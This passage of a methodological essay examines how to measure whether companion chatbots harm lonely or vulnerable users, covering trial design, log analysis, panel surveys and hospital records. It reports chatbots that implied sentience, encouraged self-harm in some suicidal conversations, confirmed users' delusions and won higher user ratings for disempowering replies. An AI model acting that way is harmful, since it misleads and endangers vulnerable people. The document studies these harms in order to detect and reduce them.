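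Companies such as Meta and OpenAI already have the means to run randomised studies, because they test new versions on some of their users. A deployer that can randomly assign users to versions to measure how much they use each one can also measure which leaves them lonelier. It would need to get users' informed consent, run a longer trial and have someone respond when a participant is in trouble, all of which cost money.

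### A trial that could support the claim

Suppose the maker of a companion app wants to show that the app's relationship-building features, which include emotional farewells, expressions of affection and unprompted messages, do not leave vulnerable users worse off. An adequate trial would have to enrol vulnerable users and compare the app with and without these features. Someone other than the company should run the trial and analyse the data.

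The researchers would recruit lonely adults and teenagers aged 13 to 17, and analyse the two groups separately. They would choose adults by their scores on a loneliness scale, and recruit extra people who use the app for more than an hour a day or have been in crisis within the past year. Including heavy users would make any harm easier to detect, because light use could make the average effect look smaller. The researchers would send people in immediate danger straight to human care instead of enrolling them. The company could then make no claim about how its chatbot treats people in immediate danger, and its advertising should say so.

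Researchers would randomly assign participants to the current app or to the same app with the disputed features switched off. This is a fairer test of exploitation than a waiting-list control. However, existing users may be upset when their companion suddenly becomes less warm, and their distress would make the current app look better by comparison. To reduce this problem, the researchers could phase the features out over several weeks and take their main measurements at three and six months. They could also randomise people who are about to start using the app. These people have not yet become attached to the features, although they will take longer to become dependent.

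The main outcomes would be loneliness, emotional dependence and sleep. The study would also measure time spent with other people and money spent on the app. Self-reports are not enough, because a person who is attached to a chatbot may play down its effects, but researchers can check some answers against sleep trackers and payment records. They would separately count serious events, such as suicide attempts, hospital admissions and cases where monitors stepped in to protect a participant. A panel that does not know which version the participant used would judge each event.

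The company would also have to report how much time users spent on each version and how much money it earned, so that the trial could measure the company's gain alongside any loss to users. If the features raised spending by 20% and made users lonelier, the company would find it hard to deny that they were exploitative. If spending rose and users fared just as well, the company could reasonably say that people were paying for something they liked.

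A regulator would set the margins before recruitment. With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, the simple formula gives about 2,100 people per group. If starting scores correlate at 0.8 with final scores, adjusting for them leaves 36% of the variation and reduces the number needed to about 760 per group. Starting scores are safe to adjust for, unlike time spent, because the assigned version cannot have changed them. With two groups in each population and one in ten people dropping out, the study would need about 3,400 people in total. That is more than the four-week UK trial enrolled, but a company with millions of users could recruit that many.

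The app should pass only if it stays within the margin on every main outcome. Otherwise a company could offset worse sleep with slightly better moods. This rule also makes a harmless app more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent outcomes, it has only a 73% chance of passing all three, so the company may want to recruit more people than the minimum.

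Stopping rules must be set before the first participant joins. An independent board would see the results for each version at fixed dates and could end the trial. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If the board checks five times at the usual 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference between two identical versions, so statisticians set stricter thresholds for early checks. The board should still stop for harm on weaker evidence than it would accept as proof of safety, and it should never stop early because the app looks safe, since dependence may take months to develop.

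The study also needs a stopping rule for each participant. If a teenager's messages or answers suggest that she is in danger, a clinician should contact her and, if necessary, take her off the app gradually. The researchers would still analyse her results under the version of the app she was randomly assigned. If they dropped everyone who had to stop, they would leave out the worst harms and the app would look safer than it is.

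To test the difference reading, the trial would also need to assign adults who are not lonely to the same two versions. The researchers could then check whether the features hurt lonely people more. An estimate of the difference between two effects is less precise than an estimate of either one, so the trial would need about twice as many people in each group to match that precision.

A company that passed such a trial would have strong evidence that the features do not make lonely adults or teenagers noticeably worse off on average over six months. It would have to keep the tested version fixed for participants while updating the app for everyone else. The trial would provide little evidence about rare disasters. If none of the 1,700 or so people who used the current app suffered a serious event, a rate of up to about 0.18%, or 1,800 people per million, would still be plausible under the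 rule of three.

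## What conversation logs can show

The logs of a large chatbot service include many of the people trials seldom reach, such as heavy users, secretive teenagers and people in crisis. Logs are therefore the best evidence of how a chatbot behaves in ordinary use, which matters most for the conduct reading of exploitation. They contain much less evidence of what happened to users after they closed the app.

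### How a deployer finds rare conversations

A deployer that studies its logs usually wants to estimate prevalence, the share of users, conversations or messages with a given characteristic. Reading conversations at random is slow when the characteristic is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 shows signs of a crisis, a reviewer who reads 2,000 will find about two. Companies therefore use a classifier to search the logs and have people check some of the results.

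The reviewers should also read some of the conversations that the classifier did not flag. Suppose it flags 5,000 out of a million. Reviewers read 500 of these and confirm 200, which suggests about 2,000 real cases among those flagged. They then read 2,000 unflagged conversations and find no cases. By the rule of three, up to 0.15% of the other 995,000, or about 1,500 conversations, could still be real cases, so the true total could be 3,500 rather than 2,000.

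A classifier that misses fewer cases usually raises more false alarms, so OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to catch more cases. Human review has limits too. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

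Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study conversations without having staff read them. A language model describes each conversation, software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group without quoting anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study conversations with Claude. The summaries revealed that a classifier meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them had also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". The summaries were sometimes inaccurate, so a deployer still needs people to compare some of them with the original conversations.

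### OpenAI's count of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT's users.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two user figures into 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

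OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially. When something is this rare, the correction for classifier error and even small changes in the method can change the result a lot. The company also said that later measurements might not be comparable. If it reports 0.10% instead of 0.15% next year, readers will need to know whether it has changed its definitions or its classifier.

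These figures count users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. A man who tells ChatGPT about his suicidal plans and then calls a crisis line at its suggestion counts the same as a man it talks out of calling. Many of these people would have been in distress without a chatbot, and the number could rise for a good reason, such as more people being willing to ask for help. Emotional attachment is the category closest to exploitation, because the chatbot may have helped to create it. But the estimate does not show how many of these users were attached before they had trouble in their lives, or whether or how the attachment harmed them.

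The share of replies to these users that fell short would be more informative. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut such replies in live traffic by 65% for mental health and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. But it did not give the rates before or after, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 30% to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%.

Without these rates, readers may mistake test scores for them. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. That figure appears to come from OpenAI's test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which 91% of GPT-5's replies complied with the company's standards. Like OpenAI's other test scores, it does not measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

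In a February 2026 update on its mental health work, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, but neither that update nor another in May revised the three estimates. In October 2026 the company published its first report on teenagers' use. Teenagers spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

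This average could include very heavy use by a few teenagers. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, they would account for 3.6 minutes of the average, or about a quarter of it. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, and cited this as a sign that its measures work. But some of these teenagers would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by briefly withholding the reminder from a random group of teenagers.

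### Anthropic's study of what Claude does to users' judgement

Sharma and colleagues went further than counting distress by also examining Claude's part in the conversation. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript seldom shows someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, decide for a user whether her partner is a bad person, or write every message she sends him.

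The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of disempowerment potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including the user's vulnerability and dependence on Claude.

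Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the severe kinds, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300. The researchers calculate that, at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with signs of severe vulnerability.

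These rates are less certain than the huge sample suggests. The first model passed on almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, so the second model did not assess the rest. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The severe category is also broad, covering fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions.

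Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had taken a step that did not fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because users who regret following Claude's advice may not return to say so, and users who still believe a delusion would not regret acting on it.

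Disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable. This is relevant to the difference reading of exploitation, but it does not show that Claude treats vulnerable people worse, because they may ask for different things, such as a verdict on a failing marriage rather than help with a spreadsheet. Disempowerment can also occur without Anthropic gaining anything, and a company with a low rate of disempowerment could still exploit people by selling them things when they are sad.

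User approval is the gain most clearly linked to potential disempowerment. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had acted on a distorted belief. Users approved less often when they had acted against their values, probably because they regretted it, as many of them said. A deployer that trained its chatbot on these ratings might therefore teach it to confirm distorted beliefs, and user satisfaction figures would improve.

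The researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's own training signals would encourage disempowering replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts, then picked the reply that scored highest on a preference model, which is used to score answers during training. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. So the preference model did not favor such replies, as users apparently did, but training with it would not have taught Claude to avoid them either.

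Disempowerment potential also rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but a release alone would not explain a rise that went on for months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about simple errors. Even if the number of disempowering conversations stayed the same, their share of the ratings would then rise. For example, if 1,000 ratings include 40 for disempowering conversations and 500 complaints about simple errors, eliminating 300 of the complaints raises the disempowering share from 4% to 5.7%. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

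### Reading the histories of people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Some came through a support group and others answered a public appeal. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide.

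The researchers read through the logs and drew up 28 codes for users' and chatbots' messages, such as expressing isolation or claiming to be sentient. A language model applied the codes to every message. Its codes matched people's only moderately well, so two of the researchers checked every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

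The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Longer conversations are the kind of gain that exploitation requires, but the romantic messages may not have caused the extra length. People who want long conversations with a chatbot may also be more likely to flirt with it.

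Anthropic's study could not have found such histories, because it examined each conversation separately. The 19 people had about 250 conversations each, and half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. An analyst who read one of these at random might find a chatbot praising a man for his physics question. That exchange would be more worrying if the analyst knew it was the 200th like it in a row and the man had stopped going to work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that some warning signs become clear only when someone connects separate conversations.

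But the 19 histories cannot show how common such harm is. Nobody knows how many similar people did not see the appeal, were too ashamed to answer it or still believe what the chatbot told them. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so all the remaining logs necessarily did. The logs are more useful as a source of warning signs and of realistic test material, which is how DelusionEval uses such histories.

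Nor can they show which of the chatbots' habits were dangerous, because there is no comparison group. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 18 of the 19 logs. If they did the same with 95% of equally heavy users who came to no harm, the claim would be useless as a warning sign. A deployer could help researchers find out with a case-control study, which compares people who were harmed with similar people who were not. Suppose the claim appeared in 60% of 200 harmed users' logs and in 20% of 200 others. Then

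odds ratio = (0.6 / 0.4) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 6

so the odds of having seen the claim would be six times as high among harmed users. Researchers can calculate this without knowing how many people were harmed overall. It would still not prove that the claim did the damage, since a deluded user may coax it out of the chatbot.

### Messages, conversations or users

The two kinds of study also show how much a rate depends on the total used to calculate it. In the logs Moore and colleagues collected from 19 people, 69 messages, or about 0.02%, expressed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's estimate for all of ChatGPT is 0.05%. The gap exists partly because OpenAI also counts implicit signs, and partly because the 19 people wrote and received so many messages that even repeated crises made up a tiny share. Their lower rate therefore doesn't mean they were at less risk than the average user.

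OpenAI's figures for suicide are hard to compare even with each other, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. For psychosis and mania, both figures use the same criteria, so they can be combined to estimate how often flagged users' messages show these signs. If flagged users send as many messages as anyone else, about one in seven of their messages (0.01 / 0.07) shows signs of psychosis or mania. If they send five times as many, about one in 35 does.

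The choice matters for harm as well as distress. A service might have 1,000 users who each have ten conversations a week and receive ten replies in each conversation. If ten of the week's 100,000 replies are harmful, one user might receive all ten, spread over five conversations, or ten users might receive one each.

| Share that is harmful or affected | One user receives all ten | Ten users receive one each |
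|---|---|---|
| Replies | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Conversations | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Users | 0.1% | 1% |

Ten harmful replies in a deployer's logs could all have gone to one user, or one each to ten users. The share of replies that were harmful is the same in both cases. The share of users affected is ten times lower in the first case, although that one user may be in far more danger than any of the ten. A regulator should therefore ask deployers for both the share of users affected and how many harmful replies each of them received.

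A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are always the same people, to 3.6%, if they are different people every week. The low end would mean a small group with a lasting illness, and the high end would mean a much larger group who each showed signs in only one week. OpenAI can probably tell which is closer to the truth for people who stay logged in.

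An overall rate also depends on what else people use the chatbot for. In Anthropic's study, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software conversations made up about 40% of all use. If their number doubled and nothing else changed, the overall rate could fall by up to 29%, even though the chatbot treated vulnerable users no better. A rate meant to show how a chatbot treats vulnerable users should be calculated from conversations with those users only.

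Nobody can rank Claude and ChatGPT by comparing Anthropic's one in 300 with OpenAI's 0.15%, because the first is a share of conversations, the second is a share of weekly users, and they measure different things.

### What outsiders could be given

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to count, which weeks to cover and whether to publish. A company that publishes such figures risks bad press that a competitor can avoid by publishing nothing. OpenAI's estimates, for example, led to headlines about a million people discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Requiring every large deployer to publish the same figures would remove this disadvantage.

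OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to describe the growth in ChatGPT use. Sharma and colleagues published their classifier instructions so that other companies can run the same analysis. Neither publication lets an outsider check a company's figures for vulnerable users.

An auditor could make some checks without reading users' messages. She could hold a few hundred test conversations with the chatbot, some with signs of a crisis, and ask the company which ones its classifier had flagged. The results would show how many crises the classifier misses, at least in conversations like hers. The Youth AI Safety Institute tried something similar from outside the company when its testers waited for parental alerts. Without the company's records, however, it could not tell whether ChatGPT had failed to recognise a crisis or had recognised it and not sent the alert.

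Researchers could also write a classifier and have the company run it on its logs. The researchers would receive only aggregate figures, such as the share of users in each age group who met their criteria, and an auditor would confirm that the company had run the code unchanged. This would let outsiders choose what to measure, which matters because a company that measures users' attachment to the chatbot may never think to count how often the chatbot discouraged them from seeing a friend.

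Some questions can be answered only with the conversations themselves. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. These records would include cases of harm and borderline cases that did not end in harm. The borderline cases would be especially valuable because they could supply the comparison group that the 19 histories lack. Companies would still decide what counted as a case, unless a regulator defined it.

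A deployer could also invite a random sample of users to donate a year of their chats to researchers, which would yield whole histories and a rate. But if 10,000 people received the invitation and 3,000 agreed, only four or five of those 3,000 would be likely to show signs of suicidal planning in any given week. People in trouble may also be less willing to agree. The deployer could send more invitations to users whom its classifier had flagged, but it would have to avoid revealing in the invitation why they had been chosen.

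### The privacy cost of finding vulnerable people

A deployer has to examine every user's conversations to find the 0.07% who may be psychotic or manic. If a service with 800 million weekly users flags that share of them and half of the flags are wrong, it would mislabel 280,000 people a week. These errors do little damage if the flags are used only for a statistical estimate, since the deployer can correct the total and delete the labels. They do much more if a label stays on someone's account and changes how the chatbot treats them, or if a stranger reads their messages as a result.

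Labeling users as vulnerable, even correctly, could make them easier to exploit. A list of lonely or suicidal users would help a safety team, but a sales team could use it to find people who are easy to pressure. The list could also leak, or a court could order the company to hand it over. A deployer that keeps such labels should be able to show that the staff and software responsible for advertising, prices and engagement cannot use them.

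The hardest conflict is over how long to keep data. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time. This protects users, but it meant that Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in rated conversations, whose composition may have changed. The researchers might have been able to explain the rise if Anthropic had kept everything, but most people who discuss their marriage with a chatbot would probably prefer that the company delete the conversation.

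As a compromise, OpenAI has tried having a model write a short "safety summary" when a ChatGPT conversation suggests a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. ChatGPT may use the summary in later conversations. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its own tests, they improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe replies about suicide and self-harm by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes.

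A deployer needs less than this for measurement. For each account, it could count the weeks with signs of a crisis and the harmful replies received, store the counts under a random code instead of a name, and delete them after a year. These counts would show whether the same people are harmed repeatedly, without anyone keeping the text. The deployer should publish totals only for groups large enough to hide individuals, which may exclude the group at greatest risk. If only six users in a small country are under 18, isolated and in crisis, an exact figure for them could reveal who they are, so an auditor may have to examine it in confidence.

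## Following users over months and years

Conversation logs do not show what happens after a user closes the app, and the main trials of chatbots as companions ended within a month. Isolation and dependence can take longer to develop, sometimes without a single alarming message. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that users can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. Finding such harm requires a panel study, in which researchers question the same people several times.

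Surveying whoever is using the app each year is no substitute for following the same people. An app's users might have an average loneliness score of 40. Over a year they all become lonelier by six points, half of them leave, and newcomers with an average score of 34 take their places. The next survey's average is still 40, although everyone in the first survey became lonelier.

### What a single survey can show

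*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated conversations. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". A deployer that looks for attachment only among users who say they came for companionship would miss many of those at risk.

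People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensively or confided more in them. The researchers also found a gap when they identified companionship use from people's descriptions or donated conversations, but they did not find it to be wider with intensive use or more confiding.

The results for isolated people are harder to read. Those with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, and the researchers found no sign that this made up for their lack of friends. They also found no sign that it went with worse well-being for isolated people than for others. Among users as a whole, intensive use went with higher well-being, but that link all but vanished among people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship. It also depended on the size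 of a person's social network:

link between intensity and well-being = 0.25 − 0.11 × network size

Network size is measured in standard deviations from the average, so the link is 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below average and 0.14 for someone one above. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The same numbers could also mean that isolated people get more out of heavy use. The intensity scale also includes questions about whether people are proud of using chatbots and would miss them, so contented users may score higher for that reason alone.

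Other surveys disagree about how AI companionship relates to well-being. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which using AI companions was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. These surveys do not show whether the chatbots changed how people felt or people's feelings led them to the chatbots.

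### Character.AI users a year later

Much of the same Stanford team ran a panel study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and, about a year later, surveyed 439 of them again. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for initial levels of both.

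Heavy use at the start did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers adjusted for starting well-being and later use. But people heavily engaged at the second survey reported lower well-being and less time with others in person. The differences were small. Use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with well-being about 0.08 standard deviations lower.

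Judging by the paper's coefficients, reduced human contact accounts for only a small part of these links, although the abstract presents it as the main explanation. Intensive users spent less time with people (−0.17), and more time with people went with higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an association through human contact of about −0.02, a quarter of the total. The remaining −0.06 was not statistically significant, but it may still be real.

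Timing is a bigger problem, because Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, human contact and well-being in the same survey and had not asked about time spent with people in the first one. A man who became depressed, stopped seeing his friends and then turned to a chatbot would produce the same data as a man whose chatbot had drawn him away from them. In a robustness check, the researchers replaced later use with simulated values for use between the two surveys. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the simulated values approached use at the first survey. That could mean that recent use matters most, or that people use chatbots more when they feel bad.

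### Do lonely people seek chatbots, or do chatbots make people lonely?

More frequent surveys help to establish the order of events. Folk and Dunn (2026, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries every four months for a year. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants reported using chatbots socially (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Dunn was also the senior author of the UBC texting trial.

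Folk and Dunn found that emotional isolation, measured with a single question, predicted more social chatbot use later, and that more use predicted more isolation later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that feeling connected is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so she would expect chatbots to affect it less.

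Chance is another possible explanation. Testing two measures in two directions makes four tests, and four independent tests would have a 19% chance of producing at least one "significant" result even if there were no real effects. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because the first pattern appeared with both measures.

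Life events could also drive both loneliness and chatbot use. The surveys covered breakups, moves and new babies, and Hedrih reports that breakups preceded a drop in social connection but no rise in chatbot use. This is evidence against breakups as the hidden cause. It is weaker evidence against a gradual onset of depression, which participants could not date in a questionnaire.

If loneliness increases chatbot use and chatbot use increases loneliness, the company could gain use from loneliness that its own product had worsened, which would be close to exploitation. But the two would not necessarily keep growing. If one extra unit of loneliness adds 0.1 units of use, and one unit of use adds 0.1 units of loneliness, the original unit leads to only 0.01 more units of loneliness, and the effect soon dies away. Continued growth would require much stronger effects, which may exist in a few people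 without showing up in an average.

### How dropout can hide harm

Suppose that 1,000 people use an app for a year. Nothing happens to 900 of them, while the well-being of the other 100 falls by two points on a seven-point scale. The average change is −0.2. If only 370 people answer the second survey, the result depends on which ones:

| Who answers the second survey | Unharmed | Harmed | Average change |
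|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 | 100 | −0.20 |
| 40% of the unharmed, 10% of the harmed | 360 | 10 | −0.05 |
| 32% of the unharmed, 80% of the harmed | 290 | 80 | −0.43 |

At the same response rate, the survey can produce an estimate of harm that is a quarter of the true level or twice it, depending on who responds. Harmed users may be too ill to answer, or they may be keen to tell someone what happened.

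The Character.AI panel also kept 37% of its participants. Most of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them, so the researchers could not contact them. Of the roughly 480 who remained, over 90% took part again. People may leave such a site because they have found a better job or because they are in crisis, and the researchers cannot tell which.

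The researchers could compare the people who returned for the second survey with those who did not. Heavy users were less likely to return, which could hide harm. People with high well-being were also less likely to return, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only the 439 who returned, a group that was less happy to begin with.

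Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout with a method that the economist James Heckman developed. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from age, chatbot use, well-being and other facts in the first survey. They then calculated for each person who returned

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is that estimated chance and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the same point. Someone with an 80% chance of returning gets a λ of 0.35, and someone with a 20% chance gets 1.40. Adding λ to the model of well-being lets the analyst estimate whether people who returned against the odds differ in ways the survey did not measure, and adjust for it.

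The correction is most reliable when some fact affects whether people return but not how they feel. The study used the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. But someone who spends her days on paid online tasks may also see fewer people, and the assumption that the number of tasks is unrelated to how she feels would then fail. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot remove every bias from unmeasured differences.

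Tracing the missing people is better than modelling their outcomes. In the example where few harmed people respond, 90 of the 630 missing people were harmed. If an independent team traced a random 100 of the 630, by phone or through relatives the participants had named, it would expect to find about 14 who were harmed and could correct the estimate. A deployer can help with this more than any university can because it knows which of the missing people still use the app every night.

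### Comparing people with themselves

Many differences between heavy and light users are there before either group opens the app. A within-person comparison removes the stable ones by comparing someone's months of heavy use with her own months of light use:

loneliness − her usual loneliness = b × (earlier use − her usual use) + everything else that changed

Shyness, poverty and a difficult childhood drop out of this equation because they are the same in every survey, but a new illness does not. People whose use never varies also contribute nothing to the estimate of b. For example, a widow who has talked to a companion chatbot for three hours every night since before the first survey would not affect the estimate, though she may depend on the chatbot more than anyone else in the study.

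### Natural experiments

A natural experiment gets round this problem when something outside users' control changes their use. Adam's Law could provide one. From July 2027, it will by default limit children in California to two hours a day with a companion chatbot, while children in many other states may have no such limit. Researchers could compare the change in each place. If the average loneliness score of heavy users in California falls from 50 to 46 while that of similar children elsewhere falls from 50 to 48, then

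effect of the limit = (46 − 50) − (48 − 50) = −2

Researchers call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the groups' trends in earlier years, so they would need to begin measuring well before July 2027. They should also focus on children who were over the limit beforehand, because an average over all young users could hide the effect. If companies apply the limit nationwide, the comparison group will disappear.

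Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chats offered a similar chance to compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds. This comparison would measure the effect of losing a companion, which may differ from the effect of never having had one. Teenagers who grieve for a month and then see more of their friends would look harmed in a survey after two weeks and helped in one after six months. Some 17-year-olds would also lie about their age or move to another app, which would make the ban's effect look smaller.

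Researchers have also tried to imitate such experiments with existing data. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined quasi-experiments on social media data with users' own accounts. The results suggest that companions comfort users at first and may increase their distress later, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. But people usually choose when to start using a companion, and they may start just as their lives are getting worse. A change that a company imposes on everyone on the same day avoids this problem.

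Companies often update their chatbots, but outsiders seldom know when. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's record of updates, so they could not tell whether any had affected their participants. With a dated list, they could have checked whether participants' well-being changed after a particular update.

### What psychiatric records can reveal

Hospital records can include people who are too ill to answer surveys, and the clinicians who write the records do not work for the deployer. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences for 38 of them, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six). The notes also described 32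 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but this is not the risk of using a chatbot, because many of the patients may never have used one and staff did not routinely ask about chatbot use. If 80% of the patients used chatbots and staff recorded every case of harm, about 0.09% of users were harmed. If 30% used them and staff recorded one case in ten, the figure is 2.3%. The records cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth. They also cannot show how the 38 would have fared without a chatbot, and the university notes that the study does not prove causation.

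The rising number of such notes does not prove that harm is increasing either. Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff, though he also believes that most cases go undetected. The case report *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) shows how easily that can happen. It describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages, spanning three months, only after taking away her phone. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so the chatbot was not the only possible cause.

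An American study covered more patients and found a smaller share. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) found that chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis in 28 of 215,712 patients (0.013%) at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The researchers describe the 215,712 as patients receiving mental health care, but later call the estimate conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. If only a small fraction of these patients had that diagnosis, the share among those who did would be much higher.

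OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania count possible signs of illness in a single week, whatever their cause. Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt write that their estimate "converges" with these figures, but it covers more than three years and counts only patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened.

The Vanderbilt study is more useful for showing who may be at risk. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was neutral. This suggests people may be especially vulnerable when psychosis is beginning. However, clinicians may ask more questions about a first episode and so hear about chatbot use more often.

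### What drug safety monitoring can and cannot teach

Drug regulators have long worked with incomplete reports of harm. Doctors and patients send in suspected side effects, and analysts look for combinations that appear too often. Applied to chatbots, the method might compare how often reports about one product mention mania with how often reports about other products do. If 50 of 500 reports about one chatbot mention mania, and 100 of 5,000 reports about the others do, then

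reporting ratio = (50 / 500) / (100 / 5,000) = 5

A ratio of five is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure risk, because nobody knows how many people used each chatbot safely or were harmed without reporting it. The ratio could also rise because a newspaper article linking one product to mania prompted more people to report the same thing.

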